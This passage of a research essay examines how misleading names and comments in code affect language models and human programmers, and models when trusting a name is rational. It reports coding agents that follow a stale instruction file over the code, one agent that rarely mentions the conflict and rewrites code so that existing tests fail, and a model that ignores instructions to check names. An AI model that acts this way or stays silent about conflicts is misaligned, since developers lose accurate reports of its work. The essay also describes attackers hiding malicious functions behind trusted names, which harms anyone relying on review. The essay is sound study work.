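DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always followed the code when a hint contradicted it, but they needed more than twice as many tokens to do so. The false hint usually didn't reduce their accuracy.

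By contrast, o3-mini resisted false comments better with more reasoning effort, but resisted false hints worse. At the high setting, hints lowered its score by 28 points. Some answers may have failed because they reached the 20,000-token limit. But its answers averaged 3,767 tokens, so at most 19% can have reached the limit, which doesn't explain the whole loss. Lam and colleagues suggest that when reasoning starts from a contradiction, more of it can make a model more confused.

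The most extreme behaviour occurred in QwQ-32B, which produced more than 32,000 tokens on four of the 479 questions, fewer than 1%. In one case that the researchers examined closely, the model computed the correct output, found that the hint contradicted it, and rechecked its work repeatedly. It then invented explanations for the difference and ended by repeating the word "Hmm" thousands of times. Lam and colleagues call this "Reasoning Collapse". A careful reader should also check such a contradiction, but the model had no good way to stop, and the task gave it no place to report that the hint was false.

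The results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B suggest that models that can reason at sufficient length can follow the code in short programs despite false text. Newer models may need less computation to do this, but CodeCrash can't show whether they do.

### Wrong names beside correct comments

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in March and April 2026 on turning obfuscated JavaScript back into readable code. One program simulated a set of points that push each other apart and gradually slow down. The obfuscated version contained the wrong names, with `attraction` in place of `repulsion` and `amplification` in place of `damping`.

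Claude kept false names in its reconstructed code in all eight standard runs on this program, and in all five on a second program that finds routes through a grid. Yet in 15 of the 17 simulation runs where it kept a false name, the same response also described the real operation correctly. For example, one response had a comment about the strength of repulsion beside a variable called `attraction`.

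A failure to understand the code doesn't explain this well. Claude also corrected false names when it received the same kind of program in readable form, although Guzmán Lorenzo ran each of those tests only once. On the obfuscated simulation, telling Claude to check every name against the mathematics made no difference, and `attraction` appeared in the code in all 12 runs. When asked to write a fresh implementation instead, Claude used `attraction` in only one of five runs and `amplification` in none.

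Claude also kept an implausible false name, using `combustion` for repulsion in all five runs of one test. It replaced the names when they all came from engineering, a recognisable but wrong subject, though names from other subjects gave mixed results. A simple preference for likely-sounding names doesn't explain this pattern.

Guzmán Lorenzo offers two readings. The first is that Claude did what it was asked. Someone who wants to recover a program's source may want the names it actually contained, and those names were the best available record of the original. The second is that Claude failed to use an ability it showed in other settings, even when explicitly told to use it. When asked for a fresh implementation, Claude no longer had an original to be faithful to and chose correct names, which partly supports the first reading. But that reading doesn't explain why Claude ignored instructions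 to verify the names, and a reader who copied the code without the comments would get only the false names.

The evidence is limited to two programs and, apart from a few runs of a smaller Anthropic model, to one model that Anthropic has since replaced. Guzmán Lorenzo designed the programs and judged by hand which comments were correct, knowing which names were false. This makes the 15 out of 17 figure less reliable than the finding that the false names remained, which is based on a script's count.

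The case shows why a test needs to score more than one part of a response. Claude would appear to have followed the false names if only its variable names were scored, and the code if only its comments were.

### Noticing a mismatch and reporting it

An attentive reader can spot a false name by comparing it with a correct comment beside it, but the comment is not an explicit warning. In a small follow-up, Guzmán Lorenzo gave the reconstructed code to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to verify each name. The model flagged false names in two of three runs but never removed all of them from the code.

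Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, measured reporting on a larger scale and with current models. Coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read and edit a whole project, start by reading an instruction file in which developers describe the project's conventions. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which this file was out of date. In one, the file's instruction was to display messages with `print`, but all the existing code used logging instead.

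Two agents added a feature to each project twice. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs and followed the file in 94% of its choices. Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of these.

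Unlike names and comments, these files tell the agent what to do. An agent that reads "use `print`" and uses `print` hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything. Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to this difference. The software passes the file to the model as an instruction and the code as the output of a tool, and developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of them. A misleading variable name is part of the code and gets no such priority, so the 86% and 94% are weak evidence of how often these models would be misled by one.

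Noticing a conflict and following the code are separate things. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own settings, telling the agents to follow existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to point out each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and both agents reported conflicts in every run. Codex CLI had almost never mentioned conflicts before, so its earlier silence wasn't due to an inability to find them. Because the added sentence contained both instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether asking the agents only to report conflicts would have changed which source they followed.

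Asking models to report conflicts can produce false alarms when a project contains few real conflicts. *DocPrism* (2025) found that models flagged an unacceptably high share of functions when asked in the usual way to find disagreements between code and documentation. Many of the warnings only pointed out that the documentation left out some detail, which doesn't make it false. Every project in Xu and Wu's experiment contained a real conflict, so their results don't show how often the same sentence would produce false alarms.

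Running the code can help separate real conflicts from imagined ones. *CASCADE* (2026) presents a way to detect conflicts between code and documentation with automatically generated tests. In one real example, the documentation said that a method ignored case when comparing text, but the method was case-sensitive. A test that compares "Cat" with "cat" exposes this conflict immediately, while someone reading the code has to notice which comparison the method uses. The test doesn't show whether the code or the documentation is wrong, though. In this case, the developers had to confirm that they wanted the code as it was, and they corrected the one wrong word in the documentation.

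## Does it excuse models that people are misled too?

Two of the four professional developers who saw the original parameter names of `replaceChars` misread the function, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't read code. A defender of language models can argue for the same leniency when a false name misleads a model.

### The argument from human practice

The defence has two premises and a conclusion:

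1. People rely on names when they read code.
2. Many of these people are competent readers of code.
3. Relying on names is therefore compatible with being a competent reader of code.

The experiments on programmers support the first premise, but they mostly show that names save effort. The evidence that false names lead people to wrong answers is weaker, consisting mainly of a few developers' misreadings and a student experiment in which the overall drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

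The second premise is safe to assume for professional developers, who write working software for a living. It is less certain for the undergraduates who predicted outputs, since most of their answers were wrong even when the code kept its original names.

If both premises hold, someone can understand code even if their answers change under alpha-renaming. Miceli-Barone and colleagues come close to denying this when they write that proper understanding requires identifying a language's invariances. But people can know about an invariance without respecting it in every judgment. A developer who misreads `replaceChars` can still know that renaming it wouldn't change what it does.

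But the conclusion doesn't show that any particular model is competent. A blunder in chess isn't evidence that a player is strong, even though strong players sometimes blunder. Someone defending a model also has to show that it has the ability and that something else kept it from using that ability.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, explain how a model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Psychologists accept that a student who knows the material can fail an exam because of nerves. With language models, they argue, researchers use the distinction almost exclusively to discount successes. A competent model might also fail because the test demands an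 unrelated skill, because it can do too little computation before answering, or because one internal process interferes with another. A false name could cause this last kind of interference in a model that can trace the code.

One of their examples resembles renaming. Language models did well on puzzles that involve continuing a pattern of letters, then did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took the drop as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. The drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

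### The same questions for students and models

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* compares people and models directly. It tests seven small language models on the same 20 functions, in the same five versions, that Nguyen and colleagues gave to 50 undergraduates. Each model went through the questions 25 times under 21 different prompts, which gives 500 answers per version. The first four models in the table were trained to reason at length before answering. The first five columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers.

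| Reader | Original | Anonymous names | Misleading names | Altered control flow | Anonymous names and altered control flow | Rank correlation with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 | 0.36 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
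| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 0.08 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 | – |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for a model as for the students, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The correlation was moderate and statistically significant for all four reasoning models, and almost zero for the other three models.

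The correlations give the defence limited support because they don't show that names caused the shared difficulty. They appear to pool all five versions, so a long function that is hard under any names would raise the correlations. The choice of language would also raise them, because both the students and the strongest model did better on the Python functions. The researchers compared which questions people and models got wrong, but not whether they gave the same wrong answers. Matching wrong answers would be better evidence that the same name had misled both.

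The correlations could also be too low, because the 600 student answers were spread over 100 combinations of function and version, and about six answers per combination give only a rough measure of difficulty. The highest correlation needs particular caution because it comes from Phi-4 Mini, which gave only 106 correct answers out of 2,500.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gives the clearest result on names. Anonymous names made no difference to its accuracy, while misleading names lowered it by 12 percentage points, so the harm came from adding false names rather than removing true ones, as in Face/Off. Most of the loss was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python. Each language had only ten functions, so two going from always right to always wrong would account for the whole JavaScript drop.

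The students lost 2.4 points with misleading names, about a fifth of the model's loss, but the students' figure is too uncertain to show whether the names misled them or the model more.

The test conditions differed too. The students could work through each function on paper, while the models' averages include results from prompts that discouraged them from thinking or cut them off after 50 tokens. The researchers class 14 of the 21 prompts as encouraging quick answers. Phi-4 Mini got none of the 20 original functions right with the plainest prompt, but 65% right when the prompt asked for a line-by-line trace and included a worked example. Its average of 6% is therefore a poor measure of what it could do, which illustrates Millière and Rathkopf's point about performance and competence.

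*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people and models can also have trouble with the same parts of a program. The study used brain recordings from 24 people reading short Java programs. Some programs contained constructs known to confuse programmers, such as `3 + V1++`, which uses a variable and changes it in the same expression. The lower the probability a language model gave such a construct, the stronger the readers' electrical signal of confusion tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.47. On clean versions of the code, the correlation was 0.05. The programs used names like `V1` throughout, so the result doesn't extend to misleading names.

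### The students who did better with false names

The results for the most experienced students seem to undermine the argument that competent readers are misled too. These students got 55.56% of their answers right with misleading names and only 40.48% with the original ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* interprets this as a sign that experts depend less on names and reason about structure, and reports that no model showed the same pattern.

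These "experts" were undergraduates who reported at least a year's experience in the language of the question. There were 11 for JavaScript and 15 for Python, with six in both groups, so the result is based on at most 20 people. The percentages come from 15 correct answers out of 27 with misleading names and 17 out of 42 with the original ones. Four fewer correct answers with misleading names would have removed the gap. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of misleading names runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 39, even before accounting for students giving several answers each.

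The mix of questions may have contributed too, since 16 of the 27 answers were about Python functions, on which the students as a whole also did better with misleading names. One model, DeepSeek-Coder, showed a similar small rise, from 9.4% to 13.4%, but it was wrong so often that this means little. The result is a reason to test professional programmers with misleading names, but it doesn't establish that experienced readers aren't misled by them.

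### Believable conclusions

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in logic for decades. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so replacing a term throughout doesn't affect it, just as alpha-renaming doesn't change a program's behaviour. Yet people judge validity more accurately when the content supports the right answer, which researchers call a *content effect*.

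Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give two arguments with the same form. The first is that all students are readers and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students, but many people accept it. They are much less likely to accept the second argument, which replaces "write essays" with "are professors".

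The researchers gave new problems of this kind to nearly 1,000 people and several language models that are now old. Both groups judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both were accurate and content made little difference.

In another task, participants chose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The rule "if they are drinking alcohol, then they must be 21 or older" is easier to check than an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers with the same logic. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary version less than half the time. This is good support for the argument from human practice, because few people would deny that mathematicians can reason logically.

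Some researchers regard content effects as adaptive. People mostly reason about familiar situations, have limited time and memory, and usually want to know what to believe, and knowledge of the world is useful evidence for that. Someone who knows that an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false can correctly infer that the argument is invalid. But a true conclusion doesn't show that an argument is valid, and the stronger effect in people and most of the models was to accept invalid arguments because the conclusion was believable. This may lead to true beliefs, but it gives wrong answers to questions about validity.

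Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect in models. Models may have copied people's mistakes from their training text, or they may have developed the same habit independently because it helps them predict text that is mostly believable. The second explanation would help the defence more, because it would suggest that the habit is useful, while copying would show only that the training text contains people's mistakes. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

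Others call the effect a bias, because the question was about validity and the model answered partly on plausibility. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measures it by comparing accuracy when plausibility supports the right answer with accuracy when it conflicts with it. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 60.9% of those with implausible ones, a difference of 39.1 points. The corresponding difference for invalid arguments was 30.5 points. Averaging the two gives a content effect of 0.348, on a scale where 0 means plausibility has no influence and 1 means it decides every answer.

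Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of "valid" and "plausible" overlapped. Adding the pattern for "plausible" to the model's activity could change its judgment of validity. A competition described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) also treats the content effect as a fault, lowering a system's score as the effect grows.

With step-by-step reasoning, the content effect fell to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in the newer Qwen3-14B. These models could therefore judge an argument's form mostly apart from its content when they reasoned this way. More reasoning doesn't always help, however. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models limited to 512 tokens often wrote steps that justified the believable answer. One accepted the conclusion that no birds are cows even though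 the premises didn't support it.

The two descriptions of content effects can both be true, because a habit that works well in everyday life can still produce errors on a particular question. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) distinguishes formal validity from what people accept as reasonable in ordinary conversation, and asks whether models follow the first or the second. The question of what `smallest` returns for `[4, 9, 2]` is not open to interpretation in this way.

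### "Human error sets no norm"

An obvious objection to this defence is that a mistake is still a mistake when people make it too. The function `replaceChars` does the same thing however many developers misread it. A calculator that got sums wrong as often as a tired but competent accountant would still be defective.

The defender can accept all of this, because the defence is only that a wrong answer doesn't prove incompetence, and that critics should apply this rule to people and models alike. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability. A critic makes this mistake by requiring a model to be right under every possible renaming while assuming, without checking, that programmers would be. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the opposite error, reading human-like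 tendencies into a model's output too easily. Similar scores from a student and a model don't show that they reached their answers in similar ways.

This answer rules out one bad inference about the model, but it doesn't show that the model is fit for a job. The owner of the calculator needs correct sums, whatever causes the wrong ones.

### Slowing down, running the code and asking

Critics can also object that competent programmers do more than read code in their heads. When something looks odd, they slow down, run the program or ask whoever wrote it. Nguyen and colleagues banned code execution, programming tools and conversation in the student experiment. The students could still slow down, and they took much longer over changed functions than over original ones.

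The small models in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* adjusted much less. In a second experiment, on 50 other functions, their correct answers averaged 911 tokens with original names and 962 with misleading ones, about 6% more. Misleading names also didn't reliably lower the models' confidence in their wrong answers. Compared with anonymous names, they lowered that confidence on 26 functions and raised it on 24.

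Other models do slow down, as DeepSeek-R1 did in CodeCrash when false hints contradicted the code. But slowing down doesn't always help people. In the card task, the slowest 15% of participants did better than chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones.

A model with a Python interpreter can also run code. It can call `smallest([4, 9, 2])` and see that it returns 9, so testing it without an interpreter puts it in the same artificial position as the students in their exam. If critics count running the program as part of a programmer's competence, they should count it as part of a model's too.

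That answer works only when the program can run. Code with missing parts may not run, and an analyst can safely run a hostile program only in isolation. Running `smallest` also doesn't show whether its author wanted the largest element. A programmer asks a colleague about that, and a model can ask its user. Xu and Wu's experiment suggests that models don't do this reliably unless told to, since only one of the two coding agents regularly mentioned that a project's instruction file and its code disagreed.

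Knowing when to check is the harder problem, because nothing prompts a model to run the code once it has confidently accepted a false name. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* therefore recommends that tools respond to suspicious names by running the code, testing it or sending it for review. A developer can build this check into the tool so that it happens even when the model is confident.

### One mistake in many places

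Even if a model were no easier to mislead than a programmer, its mistakes could do more damage. Suppose a function has a false name, and each of three human reviewers has a one in four chance of believing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three believe it is one in 64. For three copies of an equally fallible model that always respond alike, the chance is one in four. An attacker can also test names on a copy of the model until one works, then use that name against everyone who relies on the model.

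A defender can answer that people's mistakes aren't independent either. The two developers who misread `replaceChars` made the same mistake, and content effects would be harder to reproduce if each person went wrong in a different way. A model's developer can also correct a shared fault for every user at once, while nobody can retrain all programmers. In the meantime, teams can reduce the risk by using different models or requiring a test run.

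However, human review is a weaker safeguard when people and models are misled in the same way. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* treats it as an advantage when models and developers find the same code hard, because developers can then supervise the model more easily. But a reviewer is most useful for catching mistakes the model misses. If the same false name misleads both, the reviewer will tend to approve the model's mistake.

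## When is it rational to trust a name?

If a name suggests one answer and the code another, which one a reader should believe depends on how often names are right and how often the reader makes mistakes when tracing code. A simple model shows how these two rates combine.

### Two sources for one answer

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a function called `smallest` returns the smallest element of its list. The name suggests that it does. The reader also gets an answer by tracing the loop. Let *r* be the probability that the name suggests the right answer, and *t* the probability that the trace gives the right answer. Assume for now that the errors are independent, so a false name doesn't change the chance of a mistake in tracing.

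A yes-or-no question has only two answers, so when the name and the trace disagree, exactly one of them is right. The name is right and the trace wrong with probability *r*(1 − *t*). The trace is right and the name wrong with probability (1 − *r*)*t*. The odds in favour of the name are therefore

*r*(1 − *t*) : (1 − *r*)*t*.

The two sides multiply out to *r* − *rt* and *t* − *rt*, so the first is larger exactly when *r* is larger than *t*. The reader should therefore side with whichever is more reliable, names or their own tracing.

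Suppose, as an invented example, that names are right 95% of the time and the reader traces the code correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 functions, the name and the trace will disagree on 23. The name will be right in 19 of these and the trace in four, so the probability that the name is right is about 0.83. If the reader traces correctly 99% of the time instead, that probability falls to about 0.16. This reader should trust the trace over the name, even though names are as reliable as before.

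The reader who traces code correctly 80% of the time and follows this rule always ends up with the name's answer, and so scores 95% on ordinary code and 0% on a test in which every name is false. A reader with the same ability who ignores names scores 80% on both. The first reader does better as long as fewer than 20% of names are false, and can't know that a tester has changed *r* from 0.95 to 0. With anonymous names, both readers have only the trace and score 80%, so good use of the evidence would produce a 15-point drop from the first reader's score on ordinary code.

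In this model, a reader who uses both sources is never more accurate than one who always follows the better source. The second source mainly helps the reader judge how confident to be. The better source's answer is right in 76 of 77 cases when the name and the trace agree, and in 19 of 23 when they disagree.

Using both the name and the trace improves accuracy if the reader can tell easy functions from hard ones. Suppose the trace's 80% accuracy is an average of 99% on short functions and 61% on long ones, with equal numbers of each. A reader who trusts the trace on short functions and the name on long ones will be right 97% of the time on ordinary code, which is better than always trusting the name. This reader would also score almost 50% on the test with false names, where always trusting the name scores zero.

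### When reliance should fall

A reader who gives the wrong answer for `smallest` may be weighing the evidence badly or may just be bad at tracing loops. The reader who traces correctly 80% of the time is bad at tracing. Telling this reader to ignore names would lower accuracy on ordinary code, whereas practice at tracing would eventually make it rational to trust the code over the name. A reader who traces correctly 99% of the time and still follows a name that is right 95% of the time is weighing the evidence badly. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to know how well the reader does without names.

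Reliance should also fall after a credible warning, because a warning lowers *r*. If a colleague says that half the names in a project are wrong, the 80% reader should switch to the trace. A vaguer warning that brings *r* down only to 0.90 should reduce this reader's confidence but not change the answer. In Face/Off and CodeCrash, warnings only partly reduced the influence of false text on the models. This suggests that the models were poorly calibrated, and the evidence is strongest for those that could trace the code well.

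Running the code raises *t* almost to 1 for the input that the reader tries, but it may not show whether the name is accurate in general. If `smallest([3])` returns 3, the reader learns nothing about the name, because 3 is both the smallest and the largest element of the list. If `smallest([4, 9, 2])` returns 9, the result shows that the name is wrong.

### What the model leaves out

In practice, errors are often correlated. *Linguistic antipatterns* (Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol, 2015) cites Brooks's 1983 theory of top-down comprehension. According to Brooks, when a comment contradicts the code, which one programmers trust depends mainly on how well their hypothesis about the program is supported overall, not on whether the evidence is a comment or code. A reader whose hypothesis came from a false name may therefore misread the loop to match, as two developers apparently did with `replaceChars`.

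Correlation doesn't change the rule. If *b* is the probability that the name and the trace are both right, then the name is right and the trace wrong with probability *r* − *b*, and the reverse happens with probability *t* − *b*. The first probability is larger whenever *r* exceeds *t*, regardless of *b*. But correlation makes agreement weaker evidence. Suppose false names cut the reader's tracing accuracy from 80% to 40%, while true names help just enough to keep the average at 80%. When the name and the trace agree, the answer is wrong 3.7% of the time, compared with 1.3% if the errors were independent.

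The model also ignores the time tracing takes. Suppose tracing a function takes two minutes and raises accuracy from 95% to 99%. Over 100 functions, the reader spends 200 minutes to avoid four errors, or 50 minutes per error. This is worthwhile only if fixing an error takes more than 50 minutes, so a programmer who skims hundreds of well-named functions to find one feature may be using time sensibly.

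Finally, the more probable answer isn't always the one to act on. Suppose a function is called `preview_files`, but the 80% reader's trace suggests that it deletes them. The name is still probably right, by odds of 19 to 4. But if losing the files would be more than about five times as bad as making an unnecessary check, the reader should check before running the function.

### An author who may want to deceive

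All these calculations assume that false names are accidental. If a share *a* of the functions have deliberately false names, a name is right with probability (1 − *a*)*r*. For the 80% reader, the trace becomes more reliable than the name once *a* exceeds about 16%.

Suppose that one function in a project of 1,000 secretly sends passwords to an attacker, who has named it `check_licence`, and that all the other names are accurate. Names then correctly indicate whether a function is harmless 99.9% of the time. If the rule is to trust whichever method is right more often, a reviewer who traces code correctly 99% of the time should believe the names. This reviewer will be right about 999 functions but will always miss the malicious one. Malicious functions are usually far rarer than this, so a reviewer who looked only at averages might still conclude that names are safe to trust.

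Names are right about every harmless function but wrong about the only harmful one, which the average does not show. If the reviewer instead investigates whenever the trace suggests harm, there will be about ten false alarms and a 99% chance of catching the attack. That chance is well worth about 11 investigations.

An attacker can also put the false name in code that is hard to trace, where *t* is lowest, so a reviewer's average accuracy will overstate how well tracing protects against the attack. The attack works only because names are normally reliable, and a reader has more reason to believe the false name when the project's other names are accurate.

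### How often are method names wrong?

Measured rates can replace the invented value of *r*, though no study has measured exactly what the model requires. The most useful estimate for names comes from *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which examined about 1.3 million Java methods in 430 well-maintained projects from Apache, Spring, Hibernate and Google.

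The researchers started with 4,597 methods that developers had renamed without changing the code, which suggests the developers thought the old names were wrong. Many of the changes only corrected spelling or replaced a word with a synonym, so the researchers checked the cases by hand, using criteria drawn from a survey of three professional developers, and kept 2,443. That is one inconsistent name for every 531 they labelled consistent, or about 0.2%.

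This figure is much too low, because it counts only the bad names that developers had already noticed and replaced. The researchers checked a random sample of 383 names from the supposedly consistent group and judged 17 of them, or 4.4%, to be inconsistent. If the sample is representative, the projects contain more than 20 unnoticed bad names for each fixed one, and the total rate is about 4.6%. The sample is small, so the rate among the supposedly consistent names could plausibly be from about 3% to 7%.

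But not all of these names are false. Wang and colleagues call a name inconsistent if it doesn't fully convey what the method does. For example, a developer changed `getAddress` to `getDestinationAddress`. The old name was incomplete, but it wouldn't mislead a reader about whether the method returns an address. Another developer changed `getPropertyAssignments` to `createBuilder`, and that old name was misleading. Of the 2,443 names, 58% were misleading in this way. If the same share applies to the names that nobody had fixed, about 2.7% of all names are misleading, and *r* is closer to 0.97 than to 0.95.

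There is reason to expect names to be less reliable elsewhere, because these were well-run public projects and the researchers counted a name as consistent only if it had gone unchanged for a long time. Their study also covers only methods, whose names are often more informative than variable names. Feitelson found in *Reanalysis of Empirical Data on Java Local Variables* that single letters make up 33.3% of the names of variables in use for at most two lines, and 5.4% of those in use for more than 40. A name like `n` is rarely false, but it gives the reader little to weigh against the trace.

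A name that its author considers accurate can also mislead someone who interprets it differently. In *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues found, as Alpern and colleagues did, that two people rarely choose the same name for the same thing. But most developers usually understood a name once someone had chosen it. A name's reliability therefore depends partly on who reads it. A measurement by two researchers who can study the code at length may not match what a hurried reader would take from the name.

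None of these figures covers code written by language models. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compares public repositories with and without detected commits related to language models. Python function names in the first group were longer, averaging 16.0 characters against 13.7 in the second, and contained more words. Longer names can give a reader more information, but they also contain more words that could be wrong, and the study didn't measure whether the names were accurate.

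### Catalogues of misleading names

Arnaoudova and colleagues catalogued 17 "linguistic antipatterns", recurring conflicts between a name, its documentation and the code. In one, a method called `isValid` returns a whole number instead of true or false. In another, `getMethodBodies` returns nothing. In a third, the comment on a variable called `INCLUDE_NAME_DEFAULT` describes a pattern for things to exclude. The catalogue doesn't measure how common misleading names are, though it is easy to read it that way.

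The researchers looked for as many kinds of conflict as they could find, and they say their sample doesn't represent code in general. The catalogue shows how names go wrong, but it can't give a value for *r*.

Developers don't always regard these names as mistakes either. Among 30 developers who didn't know the code, 69% considered the examples poor practice, compared with 51% of the 14 developers who worked on the affected projects. The project developers removed only five of the 47 examples the researchers showed them. The name `isValid` may mislead a newcomer or a language model, but not someone who knows that the function returns an error code.

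It is also uncertain how much harm such names cause. In *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Linguistic Antipatterns Affecting APIs*, Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues studied 75 Java libraries and more than 14,000 projects that use them. Developers were 29% more likely to introduce a bug when they first used a method with one of these conflicts. But when the researchers looked at cases in detail, they found no sign that the conflicts had caused the bugs, so the correlation may have another explanation.

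### How often are comments wrong?

A comment can become false without being edited if someone changes the code it describes, which may be in another file. In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for comments that mention functions that no longer exist. One comment from January 2010 referred to `hw_perf_group_sched_in()`, which another developer removed that April. The comment was still there in version 6.18-rc1, next to a branch of code that could no longer run.

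The kernel's comments contained 83,241 mentions of functions, and the researchers' tool flagged 869 of them (1.0%) as out of date. In a check of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged mentions, 178 of the flagged ones and two of the unflagged ones were out of date. At the unflagged sample's rate, about 800 of the more than 82,000 unflagged mentions would be out of date. Including the correctly flagged ones, roughly 1.9% of all mentions would be out of date, but this estimate depends heavily on the two unflagged cases.

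Comments can also be wrong in other ways. *DocPrism* looked for any statement in a function's documentation that conflicts with the code, in 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects in four programming languages. In one example, the documentation described the result as the highest position in a list plus one, but the code never added the one. The researchers confirmed such conflicts in 211 functions, or 10.6%. They examined only the functions that their tool had flagged, so the true share is probably higher.

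| Cue | What counts as wrong | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names of Java methods | The name doesn't fully convey what the method does | About 4.6% |
| Mentions of functions in Linux comments | The function no longer exists | About 1.9% |
| Documentation of functions | At least one statement conflicts with the code | At least 10.6% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the last one counts a description as wrong if any statement in it is wrong. A reader with a yes-or-no question usually relies on one statement, which is more likely to be right than the whole description.

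### Why flagged cases give the wrong rate

A search for bad names or comments can easily produce much higher figures than these. In the Linux study, a first automatic check found no matching function for 9.9% of the mentions, about five times the estimated share of outdated ones. Most of these unmatched mentions had never matched a function, even when the comment was new. Programmers sometimes write a name like `decrypt()` to mean the operation in general, not a specific function.

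Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong names and falsely flags 10% of right ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, 90% of its warnings will be correct. If only one name in 532 is wrong, as in the Java labels, the detector will raise about 53 false alarms for every 0.9 correct warnings, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct. When Wang and colleagues moved five real detectors from a balanced test to the natural mixture, the share of correct warnings also fell sharply.

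The way researchers create wrong examples also affects how accurate a detector appears. On a collection that paired old documentation with later code, 83% of the warnings from a detector called C4RLLaMA were correct. *DocPrism* reports that the same detector flagged all 500 functions in a set of real Java code, and that only 8% of the warnings the researchers checked were correct. The share of functions it flags is therefore a poor measure of how often documentation is wrong.

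### What these rates imply for models

If *r* is about 0.95 to 0.97 for method names, many small models are right to trust them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B predicted outputs correctly only 64% of the time with anonymous names, but Gemini 3 Pro was right 98.4% of the time after researchers renamed the variables in short Python functions. These figures measure output prediction rather than answers to yes-or-no questions, so the comparison with *r* is approximate. Still, they suggest that the best models can now read short, complete functions at least as reliably as programmers name them, and should trust the code over the name when they conflict.

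The Face/Off task of choosing between two descriptions fits the model more closely because it has only two possible answers. With anonymous names, GPT-4o-mini was right 99% of the time, so *t* was about 0.99, although the code still contained some helpful outside names. With misleading names, it chose the description that matched the names 24% of the time, which is too often if *r* is 0.95.

The figure of 0.95 may be too low for this test. An incomplete name such as `getAddress` would still point to the right one of two unrelated descriptions. Names would point to the wrong one only if they belonged to a different program, which must be very rare in honest code. The relevant *r* could then be above 0.99, and the rule would favour the names. But *t* is also an average, and for many functions the code alone may leave almost no doubt. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare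 a model's confidence about each function without names with whether false names change its answer.

### When is a predictive feature spurious?

Shen and colleagues compare reliance on names with shortcut learning, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the same term. The term comes from a wider debate in machine learning about when a model should not use a feature that helps it predict the answer. Such a feature is often called "spurious", but researchers use the word in different senses.

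*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when a cow stands on a beach. The rule "answer with the name" fits this definition, since it scores 95% on ordinary code and 0% when every name is false. But under this definition, whether a rule is a shortcut depends on which conditions the model is supposed to handle, such as a company's own carefully named code or code from strangers.

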